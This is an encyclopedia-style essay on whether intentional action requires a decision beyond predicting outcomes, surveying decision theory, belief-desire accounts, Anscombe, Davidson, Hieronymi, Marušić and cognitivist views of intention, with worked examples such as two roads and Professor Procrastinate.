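# Whether intentional action requires a decision process beyond predicting outcomes

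## Predicting, evaluating, choosing and intending

Intentional action is what people do on purpose, such as posting a letter, rather than what happens to them, such as sneezing. People who act on purpose usually have some idea of what their options would bring about, and then they take one. Philosophers of action have long disagreed about whether acting on purpose requires more than predicting these outcomes. Some hold that the agent must also want an outcome, judge one option best or make up their mind. Others hold that the right kind of prediction is enough. Decision theorists and cognitive scientists have their own versions of the dispute, which now extends to computer programs that learn to predict.

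Suppose two roads lead from a village to a town. The fast road takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 90 minutes with probability 0.1. The slow road always takes 35 minutes. A courier who makes the trip every day wants to keep her average driving time low. She takes the fast road because it averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27 minutes, compared with 35 on the slow one. A traveller only needs to arrive within 40 minutes to catch his train. He takes the slow road because it gets him there in time with probability 1.0, compared with 0.9 on the fast one. The two have the same traffic data and make the same predictions about both roads. They choose differently because they have different goals, so better data would not bring them to the same choice.

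In ordinary use, "deciding" covers four things that are distinct in the example. Both drivers make conditional predictions about what would happen if they took a given road. Both evaluate the predicted outcomes, the courier by how many minutes the drive takes and the other driver by whether he catches the train. Both select a road, and both may commit themselves to it. If the courier settles on the fast road the night before and arranges to collect a parcel along the way, she will not normally go through the figures again in the morning, though she would reconsider if she heard that the road was closed.

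### What the expected-utility formula separates

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has a compact way of writing the first two of these. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o on the supposition that the agent does A. U(o), the utility of o, is a number for how good or how wanted that outcome is. The conditional predictions sit in the first factor and the evaluation sits in the second. If the courier's utility is minus the number of minutes, the fast road scores −27 and the slow road −35. If the traveller's utility is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late, the fast road scores 0.9 and the slow road 1. Only U differs between them.

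Evaluation in this sense includes how much better one outcome is than another, because a forecast and a ranking of outcomes may not settle which option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example in which rain has probability 0.6 and a walker must take an umbrella or leave it. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the forecast and the ranking are the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected value of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice.

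Theorists disagree about what utility measures. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took it to be pleasure or happiness, most contemporary decision theorists take it to be preference, and John Broome takes it to be objective betterness. If utility is pleasure, U is at least partly a prediction, since the courier can forecast how much pleasure a short drive will give her and can get it wrong. Counting that pleasure in the outcome's favour seems to be a further step, and whether that step is also a prediction is part of the dispute.

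The formula does not select a road, either. A traffic engineer could calculate −27 and −35 for the courier without choosing a road. Decision theorists add a rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility, or any one of them if several tie. If roadworks raised the fast road's average to 35 minutes, the courier's evaluation would no longer favour either road, but she would still have to pick one. The formula should also not be read as a description of mental steps, since the traveller may take the slow road without multiplying anything. It belongs to a theory of how people ought to choose, and it gets many real choices wrong when economists use it to describe how people do choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the field is as much about how beliefs and desires cohere as it is about choice.

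P_A(o) is different from the probability that the agent will do A, which is her act credence. The courier can predict that the fast road would average 27 minutes without predicting that she will take it, and a colleague who knows her habits may expect her to take it but have no opinion on how long it takes. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, P_A(o) is defined as the ratio P(A and o) / P(A), whose denominator is an act credence. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that people who are freely deciding whether to do A should not give A a probability. In that case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Jeffrey's ratio is undefined. Leonard Savage's version avoids this difficulty because it adds up the probabilities of the states of the world in which A would lead to o, which requires no act credence.

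Even a confident prediction about one's own conduct seems to fall short of a decision. Hieronymi (2026) contrasts predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it, though you expect to lose either way. People also foresee many things they do not intend. Ferrero, in *Intention*, describes an electrician who flips a switch to check that a circuit works. She predicts that the room will light up but does not care whether it does, since a dim test light would have served her as well. "Intentional" is somewhat broader than "intended", which complicates such cases. A man who keeps pumping water into a house after learning that the water is poisoned arguably poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants their deaths. Here, "foresight" means expecting to do or cause something without intending it, whether or not doing so counts as intentional.

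### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers usually distinguish predictions from desires by direction of fit. The idea goes back to a 1957 example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake and should change what he buys, but if they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. Beliefs are like the record because they should change to match the world, whereas desires and intentions are like the list because the world should change to match them.

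In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, while a desire that it be so tends to survive and disposes the person to bring it about. The traveller's belief that the road is clear disappears when he sees brake lights ahead, but his desire to catch the train remains and makes him look for another route.

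*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives counterexamples for both desire and belief. A fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win, but the desire disappears as soon as the team starts losing. A believer who admits that the existence of evil makes it look as if there is no God may still believe as firmly as before. Smith could reply that a contrary perception removes a belief only when the person accepts the perception as accurate. But accepting it as accurate means believing something, so the definition of belief would presuppose belief. This objection to the definition seems right. Direction of fit is still a useful label for typical cases, but applying it to intention cannot by itself prove that an intention is not a kind of belief.

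Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that prediction alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning about the world, he held, only discovers which things cause which, and if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect, knowing the connection between them cannot concern us. For example, someone with no errand in a town can know how long each road there takes and still stay at home. Reasoning still has a large part in Hume's account, because it directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere. A person who desires an end also comes to desire whatever they believe will bring it about, and stops desiring the means on finding that belief false.

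People often act coolly, though, with no desire that they can feel, and say that reason moved them. Hume answered that some passions, such as kindness to children, are calm. They cause little disturbance, and we know them more by their effects than by any sensation. But a desire that nobody needs to feel is hard to identify apart from the action it explains. Many philosophers now accept this and, according to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, use "desire" to mean simply a state that motivates. In that sense, it is nearly trivial that all motivation involves desire, and the question becomes whether a belief could ever be such a state.

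The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the belief-desire account its standard modern form. He set it out in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) and partly took it back in "Intending" (1978), both reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). In 1963 he held that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believe that what they are doing is an action of that kind. Pro attitudes include moral principles and passing urges, and someone can have one towards an action without ever thinking it worth doing, such as a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint.

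Davidson's second claim was that this pair causes the action. He argued that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the point with Larry, who goes to the barber wanting both a haircut and a cream soda, which he believes the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the visit. Davidson thought that if Larry went for the haircut, the only good account of what makes that his reason is that his desire for a haircut, with the matching belief, caused him to go.

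On this account, intention is not a separate state. Saying that Larry went "with the intention of" getting a haircut redescribes his going in terms of the desire and belief behind it. Intentional action therefore requires more than prediction, because it requires the pro attitude, but it does not also require a decision. Davidson considered this an advantage because he wanted to avoid appealing to mysterious acts of will.

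### Davidson's change of mind

Davidson himself gave an example of a difficulty with the account. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he never chose to let go. Davidson required that the desire and belief cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way was.

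In 1963, Davidson expected intending to be easy to explain once he had explained acting with an intention. He changed his mind because of what he called pure intending. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house, for example, and never cut a board. There is no action here for a desire and a belief to explain, so talk of intention cannot be a way of redescribing one. Davidson argued that pure intending is not a marginal case. When he writes the word "action", he is already set on writing the "c" while still writing the "a", and his attitude to the unwritten letters is hard to distinguish from his attitude just before he began. Any action that takes time therefore seems to contain the same state as pure intending. He later called intending the hardest of the concept's three uses, and said that the other two, acting intentionally and acting with an intention, depend on it.

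Davidson concluded that an intention is an "all-out" judgement, meaning a judgement that the action is desirable outright and not just in some respect, given what the agent believes about the circumstances. He rejected the view that it is a belief that one will act, chiefly because reasons for intending to do something are generally not reasons for expecting to do it. He also distinguished it from ordinary desire. Wanting something sweet amounts to holding that eating a sweet thing is desirable in so far as it is sweet, which is compatible with its being undesirable in so far as it is poisonous, so it would be unreasonable to eat it on the grounds of its sweetness alone.

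According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most later philosophers have followed Davidson in treating intention for the future as a state that does not reduce to action, but fewer have accepted that the state is a value judgement. Ferrero notes that the theory has trouble with a choice between equally good options. The courier faces such a choice after the roadworks, and she can intend to take the fast road without judging it better. The theory also leaves open how an intention, once formed, guides later thinking, though Davidson did write that a present intention need not be anything like a resolve or a commitment. It rests on the agent's present view of the situation, and if that view turns out to be wrong, there is in general no reason to act as intended.

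### Three questions and the main answers

Asking whether intentional action needs more than prediction therefore means asking three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

1. Does choice need values that are not themselves predictions? The two roads suggest that it does. Anyone who denies it has to show that the courier and the traveller differ, somewhere further down, in what they predict.
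2. Is a decision a state other than a belief about one's own future? A person could accept that values are indispensable and still hold that they do their work by leading the agent to believe "I will take the fast road", and that this belief is the decision.
3. Does commitment add anything to both? The Davidson of 1978 answered yes to the first two questions but did not make commitment a necessary part of intention.

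The main positions are these:

- Defenders of the belief-desire view, from Hume and the early Davidson to Neil Sinhababu today, hold that a desire and a belief about means can together produce intentional action, with no third kind of state.
- The later Davidson held that an intention is an outright judgement in favour of an action.
- Anscombe held that intention and prediction differ in the kind of reasoning that justifies them.
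- Michael Thompson, who draws on Anscombe, denies that intending is a mental state and holds that to intend something is already to be under way towards doing it.
- Cognitivists about intention hold that an intention is, or includes, a belief that one will act; Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, defend the strong version, on which it is nothing more than such a belief, held on the basis of practical reasoning.
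- Michael Bratman's planning theory, in the summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes intention a distinctive attitude that controls conduct and resists reconsideration.
- Some proponents of predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives and acts by reducing the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input, hold that the brain moves the body by predicting the sensations of a movement and then making them come true, so that desire needs no separate place in the explanation.

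## Deciding as answering a different question from predicting

Anscombe holds that intention and prediction differ in the reasoning behind them, and she starts from sentences that can express either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) gives the example "I am going to fail this exam." A student who has failed every other exam in the course may say this as a prediction, while one who wants to annoy her parents may say it to express an intention. Grammar cannot distinguish the two uses, but the students will answer "Why?" differently. The first will give evidence that she will fail, and the second will say what attracts her about failing.

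In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe used "prediction" broadly enough to cover orders, expressions of intention and what she called estimates of the future. Only estimates are predictions in the narrower sense of beliefs judged against evidence. An expression of intention can still turn out false, because the speaker lied about what she intended or did not do it. Anscombe thought introspection could not explain what intention is, and looked instead at how speakers would justify what they said. Reasons for an estimate suggest what is likely, while reasons for an expression of intention suggest "what it would be good to make happen" (quoted in Marušić and Schwenkler, *Agency and Evidence*).

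The distinction between evidence and reasons for acting seems to blur if the student says that she might fail because she always does what she wants. Speaks points out that this is evidence only if she already intends to fail. A larger difficulty is that the test relies on this distinction, which Anscombe wanted to explain. She defined intentional actions as those to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies, but she saw that this risked circularity, because the obvious way to pick out that sense is as a request for a reason for acting. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a description of one's own future action expresses an intention, and not a mere prediction, if this question applies to it. The question can apply even when the answer is "for no particular reason". The courier who picks the fast road when both roads average 35 minutes has no reason for preferring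 it, but it still makes sense to ask her for one.

### Whether I will and whether to

Stuart Hampshire's *Freedom of the Individual* (1965) describes two routes to a view of one's own future. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses this image as the basis for its account of how deciding differs from predicting. The paper is a draft dated 20 April 2026, and details may change before the Aristotelian Society publishes the final version in its *Proceedings*. Hieronymi was due to present it to the Society in London on 18 May, and her handout for the talk, *Decision and Prediction*, makes the same argument.

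In Hieronymi's example of the match, the player who expects to lose has asked whether she will lose, a question she could ask about anyone in the tournament. She answers it with evidence, such as her opponent's better form, and forms an ordinary belief about herself. The player who throws the match has asked whether to lose. She cannot ask that question about somebody else, because it is not about anyone. She answers it with whatever she takes to count in favour of losing, such as a bribe, and forms an intention.

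On Hieronymi's account, this player treats the bribe as a good reason to lose by using it to settle whether to lose. She need not also believe that it is a good reason. Hieronymi holds that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency, so they can go straight from reasons for acting to a view of what they will do, until something shows that they are wrong. The player therefore doesn't need evidence that she usually does what she decides before she can believe that she will lose.

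She adapts a case of Christine Korsgaard's to show that predicting never amounts to deciding. Neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them, but believing it does not get you out of your chair. If they controlled only your body, you would walk, but not intentionally. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk. You will then decide because of a reason to walk, such as the fresh air, and not because of the evidence that you are about to go. Even if you know that you will decide to walk, you have not yet decided.

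The case is strong evidence against the idea that any confident prediction of one's own action can serve as the decision to do it, but a decision could still be a special kind of belief. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that intending is believing, but they mean a belief that the agent reaches by weighing reasons for acting. You do not reach your belief about the scientists' plan that way, so their view is compatible with the case. Hieronymi herself says that deciding leaves a person with a view of the future, so her argument separates two kinds of reasons more clearly than two kinds of mental state.

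### The two standpoints

Philosophers influenced by Kant often describe the same difference as one between two standpoints. People take the theoretical standpoint when they look at themselves as an observer would and ask what they will do, and the practical standpoint when they ask what to do. Kant wanted to reconcile human freedom with science, and argued that scientific methods cannot reveal the activity of the rational will. Later Kantians mostly keep the two standpoints but drop his metaphysics. In "Morality as Freedom" (collected in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, 1996), Korsgaard argued that to do anything, someone who knows that a device controls her decisions must ignore this and decide as if she were free. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran held that people who can learn their own minds only from evidence, as an observer would, are alienated from them.

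Some self-predictions do seem evasive in the way this picture suggests. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that savings or home repairs would be better, but explains that he is only predicting. He is speculating about his own conduct when it is up to him. Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart went further in 1958, holding that a man who claims to predict his own future actions with certainty from past experience implies that those actions will be to some degree involuntary.

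Hieronymi objects to two conclusions that the picture encourages. One is that people may, or must, ignore predictions about themselves when they decide. The other is that it is unreasonable to decide about something while regarding it as certain, at least from the same standpoint. The issue also matters to the debate on free will, because some philosophers rely on separating the standpoints to show that people can be free even if their behaviour is predictable.

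She uses everyday examples to argue against ignoring predictions. It makes sense to consider whether you are likely to forget a password or lose your nerve at a crucial moment. A player might throw a match because she predicts she will lose anyway and wants to save her strength. You might go for a walk now because you believe the neuroscientists will send you anyway and you are tired of waiting. In each case the prediction is one of the reasons for the decision and does not replace it.

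### Being certain of a choice one has yet to make

Her argument about certainty rests on what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they also think they should do. You may be certain that you will take a job or marry your partner. Your best friend is certain for the same reasons, since you both know what you care about and what you will find convincing. You still have to decide, and it would be unreasonable to skip the decision just because you already know how it will turn out. Sometimes the prediction helps to justify the choice. A witness may agree to testify partly because she is certain that she will tell the truth.

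A defender of the two standpoints can reply that your certainty, unlike your friend's, comes from a decision you have already made, because you have thought about the reasons for taking the job and found them sufficient. Philosophers call this kind of certainty practical knowledge. The witness is certain only of a conditional prediction, that she will hold firm if she decides to testify. On this reading, neither you nor the witness is certain of a choice you have yet to make.

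Hieronymi concedes that it is usually pointless to deliberate about something your efforts cannot affect, such as whether you will die one day. It is pointless because you cannot affect the outcome, not because you are certain of it. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness whatever you do. You are uncertain whether it will develop, but you still have nothing to decide about that. With the job, you are certain that you will take it, but you still have a decision to make, because you are certain only because you are certain that you will decide to take it.

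Hieronymi also concedes that deciding involves alternatives, because the question whether to walk can be answered yes or no. But she argues that you can regard the future as both open and certain. It has to be open in the sense that it depends on your decision, and you may have no doubt about how you will decide. To think otherwise, according to Hieronymi, is to confuse this sense of "open" with uncertainty. Nor do you need to seriously consider the future in which you stay at home. When people settle whether twice two is four, they reject the answer no without having to imagine a world in which it is correct.

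The suggestion that you have already decided is harder to answer. If you and your friend predict from the same facts, and those facts are your reasons for acting, you could hardly reason from them to the prediction without also reaching the decision. Hieronymi therefore turns to predictions that people take on trust. Suppose your friend or your therapist tells you that you will adopt a child. You believe her and say, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is complicated and momentous, and you do not yet see the reasons as she predicts you will. If being confident prevented you from deciding, you would have to give up her prediction, or lose sight of it, before you could make up your mind. Hieronymi thinks that instead, as you came to see the reasons for adopting, you would grow more confident that she knew you well.

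This seems right about confident belief, but less clearly right about complete certainty. Someone who says "I know I will" before weighing the reasons may only be reporting which way they lean, and few people would trust a friend's forecast so fully that nothing could make them doubt it. Decision theorists debate a more precise version of this question, which is whether agents can have act credences (degrees of belief that they will take a given option) for the options they are considering.

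Hieronymi's other example is less convincing. You pay the neuroscientists to make sure you decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning you lose your resolve and decide to stay on the couch, still confident they will change your mind. At 7:30 you think, "eh, fine", and go. Until then, you have decided to stay but expect to go, so it is not a happy case until the end.

### When the two routes lead to different futures

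What people predict they will do can also conflict with what they think they should do, or even with what they intend. Anscombe closed *Intention* with an example from the Gospels, in which Jesus tells St Peter that Peter will deny knowing him. Peter might believe this because Jesus said it and still intend not to deny him, yet he later does. Hubbs (2018), in *Anscombe on How St. Peter Intentionally Did What He Intended Not to*, discusses her puzzling conclusion that Peter intentionally did what he intended not to do.

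Recent discussion has centred on Professor Procrastinate, an example Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, even though nothing would prevent him from writing. The review would then be seriously late or never appear, which is worse than if he had declined. Philosophers called possibilists hold that he should accept, because he could accept and then write the review, while actualists hold that he should decline, because he would put it off.

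Like Procrastinate, the witness uses a prediction about herself as a reason when she counts on her own steadfastness, and Hieronymi points out that there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. In Hieronymi's view, Procrastinate is in trouble because his reasons for acting support a future in which he writes the review, while the evidence supports one in which he does not. If he had conflicting evidence about whether the butler was guilty, he could suspend judgement, but he can put off deciding about the review only for a time, because eventually one future or the other will come about.

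Hieronymi thinks the best response is to find a way to make the prediction false, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Procrastinate could make a side bet that he will finish the review on time. He would still be treating his later self as someone he cannot count on, which she regards as an ordinary form of weakness of will. If he can find no such strategy, he should decline the review, because simply resolving harder would be irresponsible given what is at stake for other people. Oedipus had no better option than to resist the prophecy that he would kill his father, but his problem was never a lack of resolve, and the Fates had to deceive him to bring about the killing.

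Hieronymi limits the charge of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for deceiving oneself about one's freedom, to two pretences. Some philosophers would bring it against anyone who plans around their own weakness. The first pretence is that a prediction settles what people will do without any input from them, which is how White's friend talks about the track. The second is that a resolution can settle the future by itself. Sartre's gambler wants this of his resolution to stop gambling, but he has to keep it up each time he is tempted. Procrastinate is guilty of neither if he declines because he expects to put the work off, since he does not deny that the delay would be his own doing. People who have made no plan and now face the temptation they expected to give in to still have to choose, and if they give in, the prediction comes true because they decided badly.

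### Promising against the evidence

Berislav Marušić's *Evidence and Agency* (2015) is stricter about predicting one's own conduct. Its main example is a marathon that allocates starting places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but Marušić and Schwenkler argue that you cannot treat the two chances alike. Your decision to run has to be conditional on getting a place, because that is not up to you. It cannot also be conditional on your running, because running is up to you and deciding to run if you run makes no sense. It would also be incoherent to conclude both that you will run and that there is a 20% chance you won't.

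Marušić calls it epistemic evasion when you settle whether you will do something that is up to you by consulting the evidence rather than the reasons for and against doing it, because you are trying to predict when you should decide. If you are considering running a marathon, for example, you may still use the evidence to judge how difficult it will be, which bears on whether it is worth the effort and whether you should join a training group. But you should not use the evidence to forecast whether you will run.

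This helps to explain how people can sincerely make promises that many others have broken. A couple who promise to stay faithful for life, or a smoker who resolves to quit, may know the statistics. Marušić argues that because keeping the promise is up to them, they can believe they will keep it based on their reasons for keeping it, even if the evidence alone would not support the belief. They therefore do not have to ignore the evidence or promise something they do not believe they will do. Marušić and Schwenkler add that such a belief may fall short of knowledge. Similarly, they suggest, someone who often makes mistakes may do a long calculation correctly and still not know the answer, because of the evidence of their past mistakes.

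White replies with the example of a phone call. It would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day if you were kind to her, but from experience you expect to say something cruel, so it seems wiser to send an email. On Marušić's account, predicting your own cruelty means treating it as if it were not up to you. White answers that you are only treating it as something you cannot settle in advance, because you suspect that you will abandon any resolution to be kind once she is on the line. You can accept this and still take full responsibility for whatever you say.

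White seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. People can make a resolution before the call, but they cannot make in advance all the later choices needed to keep it. Marušić also argues that relying on such predictions makes the weight of a reason depend on how likely one is to act on it. In White's counterexample, a man called Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He knows that if he goes in, he will probably walk out again without confessing. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. The prediction affects his decision but does not reduce the weight of his reason to confess.

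### Profiting from one's own failings

White thinks an act can be wrong even if a person's expected failings make it advantageous. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he reasons that he may as well do it now, while it would make him more popular. White thinks Pierre is merely finding an excuse to give in. Frank Jackson, however, holds that people should choose the act with the highest expected value, taking into account how they will probably behave later. Pierre's reasoning then looks sound, since betraying his friend for some benefit is better than betraying her for none.

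His rule for such cases compares three courses of action:

- A is the ideal course, such as calling your mother and being kind, or keeping the secret.
- B is second best, such as sending an email, or revealing the secret now and gaining something by it.
- C is what will probably happen if you aim for A, such as calling and being cruel, or revealing the secret later to no purpose.

A reason for preferring B to C counts in favour of B only if it is not also a reason for preferring B to A. Sparing your mother's feelings passes this test, because a kind phone call would spare them too. Pierre's popularity fails it, because revealing the secret would make him more popular than keeping it would, and his duty to his friend outweighs that benefit. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint, since it stops people from using their own expected failings to gain what they would have to give up if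 they were more reliable. Pierre could still reveal the secret now if he expected that he would otherwise let it slip at a time when revealing it would harm his friend much more.

Hieronymi agrees about both versions of Pierre but states the principle differently. She holds that people choosing a second-best plan should keep to the reasons they would want to act on if they could rely on themselves.

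Schwenkler and Bierson argue in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* that White's rule excludes too much. Suppose a billionaire will make a massive gift to charity if you complete a marathon in six months. You doubt you would keep up the training, and queuing to register would make you miss your child's piano recital. The recital is a reason to prefer declining even to registering and finishing the race, so under White's rule it cannot count in favour of declining at all, which is hard to believe. They also object that Marušić makes people hold themselves to a different standard from the one they apply to everyone else. Anyone advising on who should become a firefighter would consider whether the candidates were cowards, and a candidate who knows she is one should consider it too.

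Schwenkler and Bierson base their own explanation of what Pierre does wrong on a different distinction of Anscombe's. Some considerations concern an action's good or bad results, as when someone says you can't move a box because the shelf would fall. Others rule an action out, as when someone says you can't castle in chess because it would break the rules. A player who has already moved her king does not weigh the rule against the advantages of castling. Schwenkler and Bierson think the duty to keep a friend's secret works like the rule, so the fact that Pierre will probably break it later does not allow him to discount it.

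To test this, they change the case so that there is no trust to betray. Leanne's friend tells her a harmless secret and bets her $20 that she cannot keep it until the end of the night. If Leanne is very likely to lose the bet anyway, it seems fine for her to tell the secret when doing so will do her some good. White's rule does not account for this difference between Leanne and Pierre, which favours the rival explanation. But the rival explanation is less precise, because Schwenkler and Bierson allow that strong enough reasons can justify breaking a promise or even stealing, so someone still has to judge which reasons a given duty excludes.

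### Advice for Professor Procrastinate

An example with invented numbers shows where these views diverge. Suppose that a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by the next-best person is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. Declining also gives Procrastinate free evenings worth 2, which he would otherwise spend at his desk whether or not he wrote anything. Declining is therefore worth 6 + 2 = 8, and accepting is worth 10 times the probability that he would write the review. If he has not yet promised anything, the views imply the following advice.

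| View | 20% chance that he would write | 70% chance that he would write |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Decline (8 against 2) | Decline (8 against 7) |
| White | Decline (6 against 2) | Accept (7 against 6) |
| Schwenkler and Bierson | Decline (8 against 2) | Decline (8 against 7) |
| Marušić | Accept and resolve to write (10 against 8) | Accept and resolve to write (10 against 8) |

White's advice differs from Jackson's in the last column because White leaves out the evenings, which are a reason to prefer declining even to accepting and writing. Schwenkler and Bierson do not object to counting the evenings, just as they would count the recital. But if Procrastinate had already agreed to write the review, they would not let him back out for the sake of his evenings. In an earlier version of the case by Holly Smith, a graduate student in the professor's own department asks him for comments on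 a paper. Schwenkler and Bierson similarly say that the professor's position in the department may oblige him to say yes and arrange for someone to hold him to it.

Marušić's advice is the same however likely Procrastinate is to write the review, because Procrastinate is supposed to decide by comparing writing it with declining. This is hard to accept when the probability is 20%, since the editor will probably get no review. Marušić does allow a habitual gambler to stay away from casinos because he would probably gamble there, and one might similarly defend declining as a way to avoid letting the editor down. But the gambler stays away to help himself keep his decision not to gamble, whereas Procrastinate would be giving up the review itself.

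Hieronymi's suggestion of a side bet would remove much of the disagreement. If a bet cost him little and raised his chance of writing the review to 90%, accepting would be worth about 9, and he should accept on all four views.

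## Intention as a belief about what one will do

Hieronymi's cases leave open whether the state a decision produces is a belief. Cognitivists hold that it is, or at least that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it.

In "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971), the British philosopher Paul Grice supported the weaker claim with an imaginary conversation, which *Why Cognitivism?* quotes in a critical survey of the arguments for cognitivism. A man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend tells him he will enjoy it. The man answers that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. The friend objects that he should have said he would go if he was not in prison. Grice concluded that people who say without qualification that they intend to do something imply that they do not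 think it doubtful that they will do it.

Ignorance also seems to rule out intention. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark imagines someone who is about to open a door and has no idea that this will let a cat out. She does not intend to let the cat out. The case shows that intending requires some awareness of what one is about to do, but not that it requires confidence.

In "Practical Reasoning" (1976), Gilbert Harman thought that this belief distinguishes intending from wanting, hoping and wishing. He also used it to argue that the same principle governs reasoning about what to do and reasoning about what is true. Suppose the courier intends to be in the town at noon, also intends to be at her sister's house then, and knows that she cannot do both. If each intention includes a belief that she will act on it, she has three beliefs that cannot all be true, so her plans are irrational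 for the same reason that contradictory opinions are.

Kieran Setiya similarly explains why people who intend an end should also intend the means. Suppose you intend to catch an early train, and believe you will catch it only if you now intend to set an alarm and that intention leads you to set it. If you also believe that you will catch the train, your beliefs imply that your intention will lead you to set the alarm. On Setiya's view, believing this amounts to intending to set it. If you intend to catch the train but not to set the alarm, you have failed to draw a conclusion from what you already believe.

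Setiya calls the argument from language the most powerful. People normally express a belief by asserting something, and they often express an intention by asserting that they will act. *Why Cognitivism?* answers that sentences of this form can express other attitudes, as when an unprepared student says "I'm going to pass the exam" to reassure himself. "I'd like an espresso" arguably expresses a desire without reporting it, and "I'm going to leave" could express an intention in the same way. Davidson suggested that belief may be implied by saying that one will act, rather than by intending to. In that case, Grice's concertgoer misled his friend but could still have intended to go.

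Planning gives cognitivists a better argument, because it concerns what people do with their intentions. Marušić and Schwenkler describe Petra, who intends to be in Paris in February, so she arranges to meet friends there and books a bicycle tour to Versailles. These plans make sense if she believes she will be in Paris, but are puzzling if she regards that as an open question. Merely wanting to go, however strongly, would not require her to plan on going.

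### Velleman's self-fulfilling predictions

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the philosopher David Velleman identified intentions with beliefs that make themselves true. He holds that agents have a standing desire, which may be unconscious, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, and that they can satisfy this desire by doing what they expect to do. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will go to bed, she gains an extra motive to do so, which may be enough to decide the matter.

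Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose Tamsin's motivation to go to bed has a strength of 5, her motivation to read has a strength of 6, and expecting to do either one adds 2 to her motivation to do it. If she predicts that she will go to bed, her motivation to do that is stronger, by 7 to 6. If she predicts that she will read, her motivation to read is stronger, by 8 to 5, so either prediction would come true if she made it. But if her motivation to read had a strength of 9, she would read whatever she predicted. Velleman accepts that people therefore cannot decide to do what they are already very strongly motivated to do.

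Not every self-fulfilling prediction is an intention. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) describes an insomniac who believes he will not fall asleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake, but does not intend to stay awake. Velleman therefore requires that the agent make the prediction out of a desire for it to come true, and recognise it as self-fulfilling.

When Tamsin knows that either prediction would come true, she has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. She can affirm "any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong". He compares her with a doctor who says where a nurse will take a patient. The nurse will go wherever the doctor says, so the doctor can correctly name any of several places, even if the doctor has conclusive evidence of which place he is going to name.

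Velleman uses this to explain why the future feels open. In a passage that Holton quotes in *Free Will XV*, Velleman distinguishes causal openness from epistemic openness. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not settle what will happen. It is epistemically open if they do not settle how someone must describe it to be correct. Tamsin's choice could be epistemically open even if the laws of nature already guarantee that she will read. Velleman thinks people mistake their licence to say different things about what they will do for the possibility of doing different things.

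Fernandes doubts that this licence is what makes people feel free. A man could be so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would, but so frightened of crocodiles that he knows he cannot form that belief. He would satisfy Velleman's condition, since the prediction would come true if he made it, but he would not feel free to swim. To feel free, he would also have to feel able to make the prediction, and that feeling is very close to the sense of freedom Velleman wanted to explain. Fernandes prefers the rival explanation that people feel free partly because they do not yet know what they will decide.

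### Belief before evidence

Once Tamsin believes that she is going to bed, she will have evidence for it, because she knows that the belief will make itself true. But she has no such evidence before she forms the belief. Grice, Rae Langton and Setiya have argued that knowing a belief would be true if you held it does not justify forming it. Langton calls this kind of belief faith, and Setiya calls it wishful thinking.

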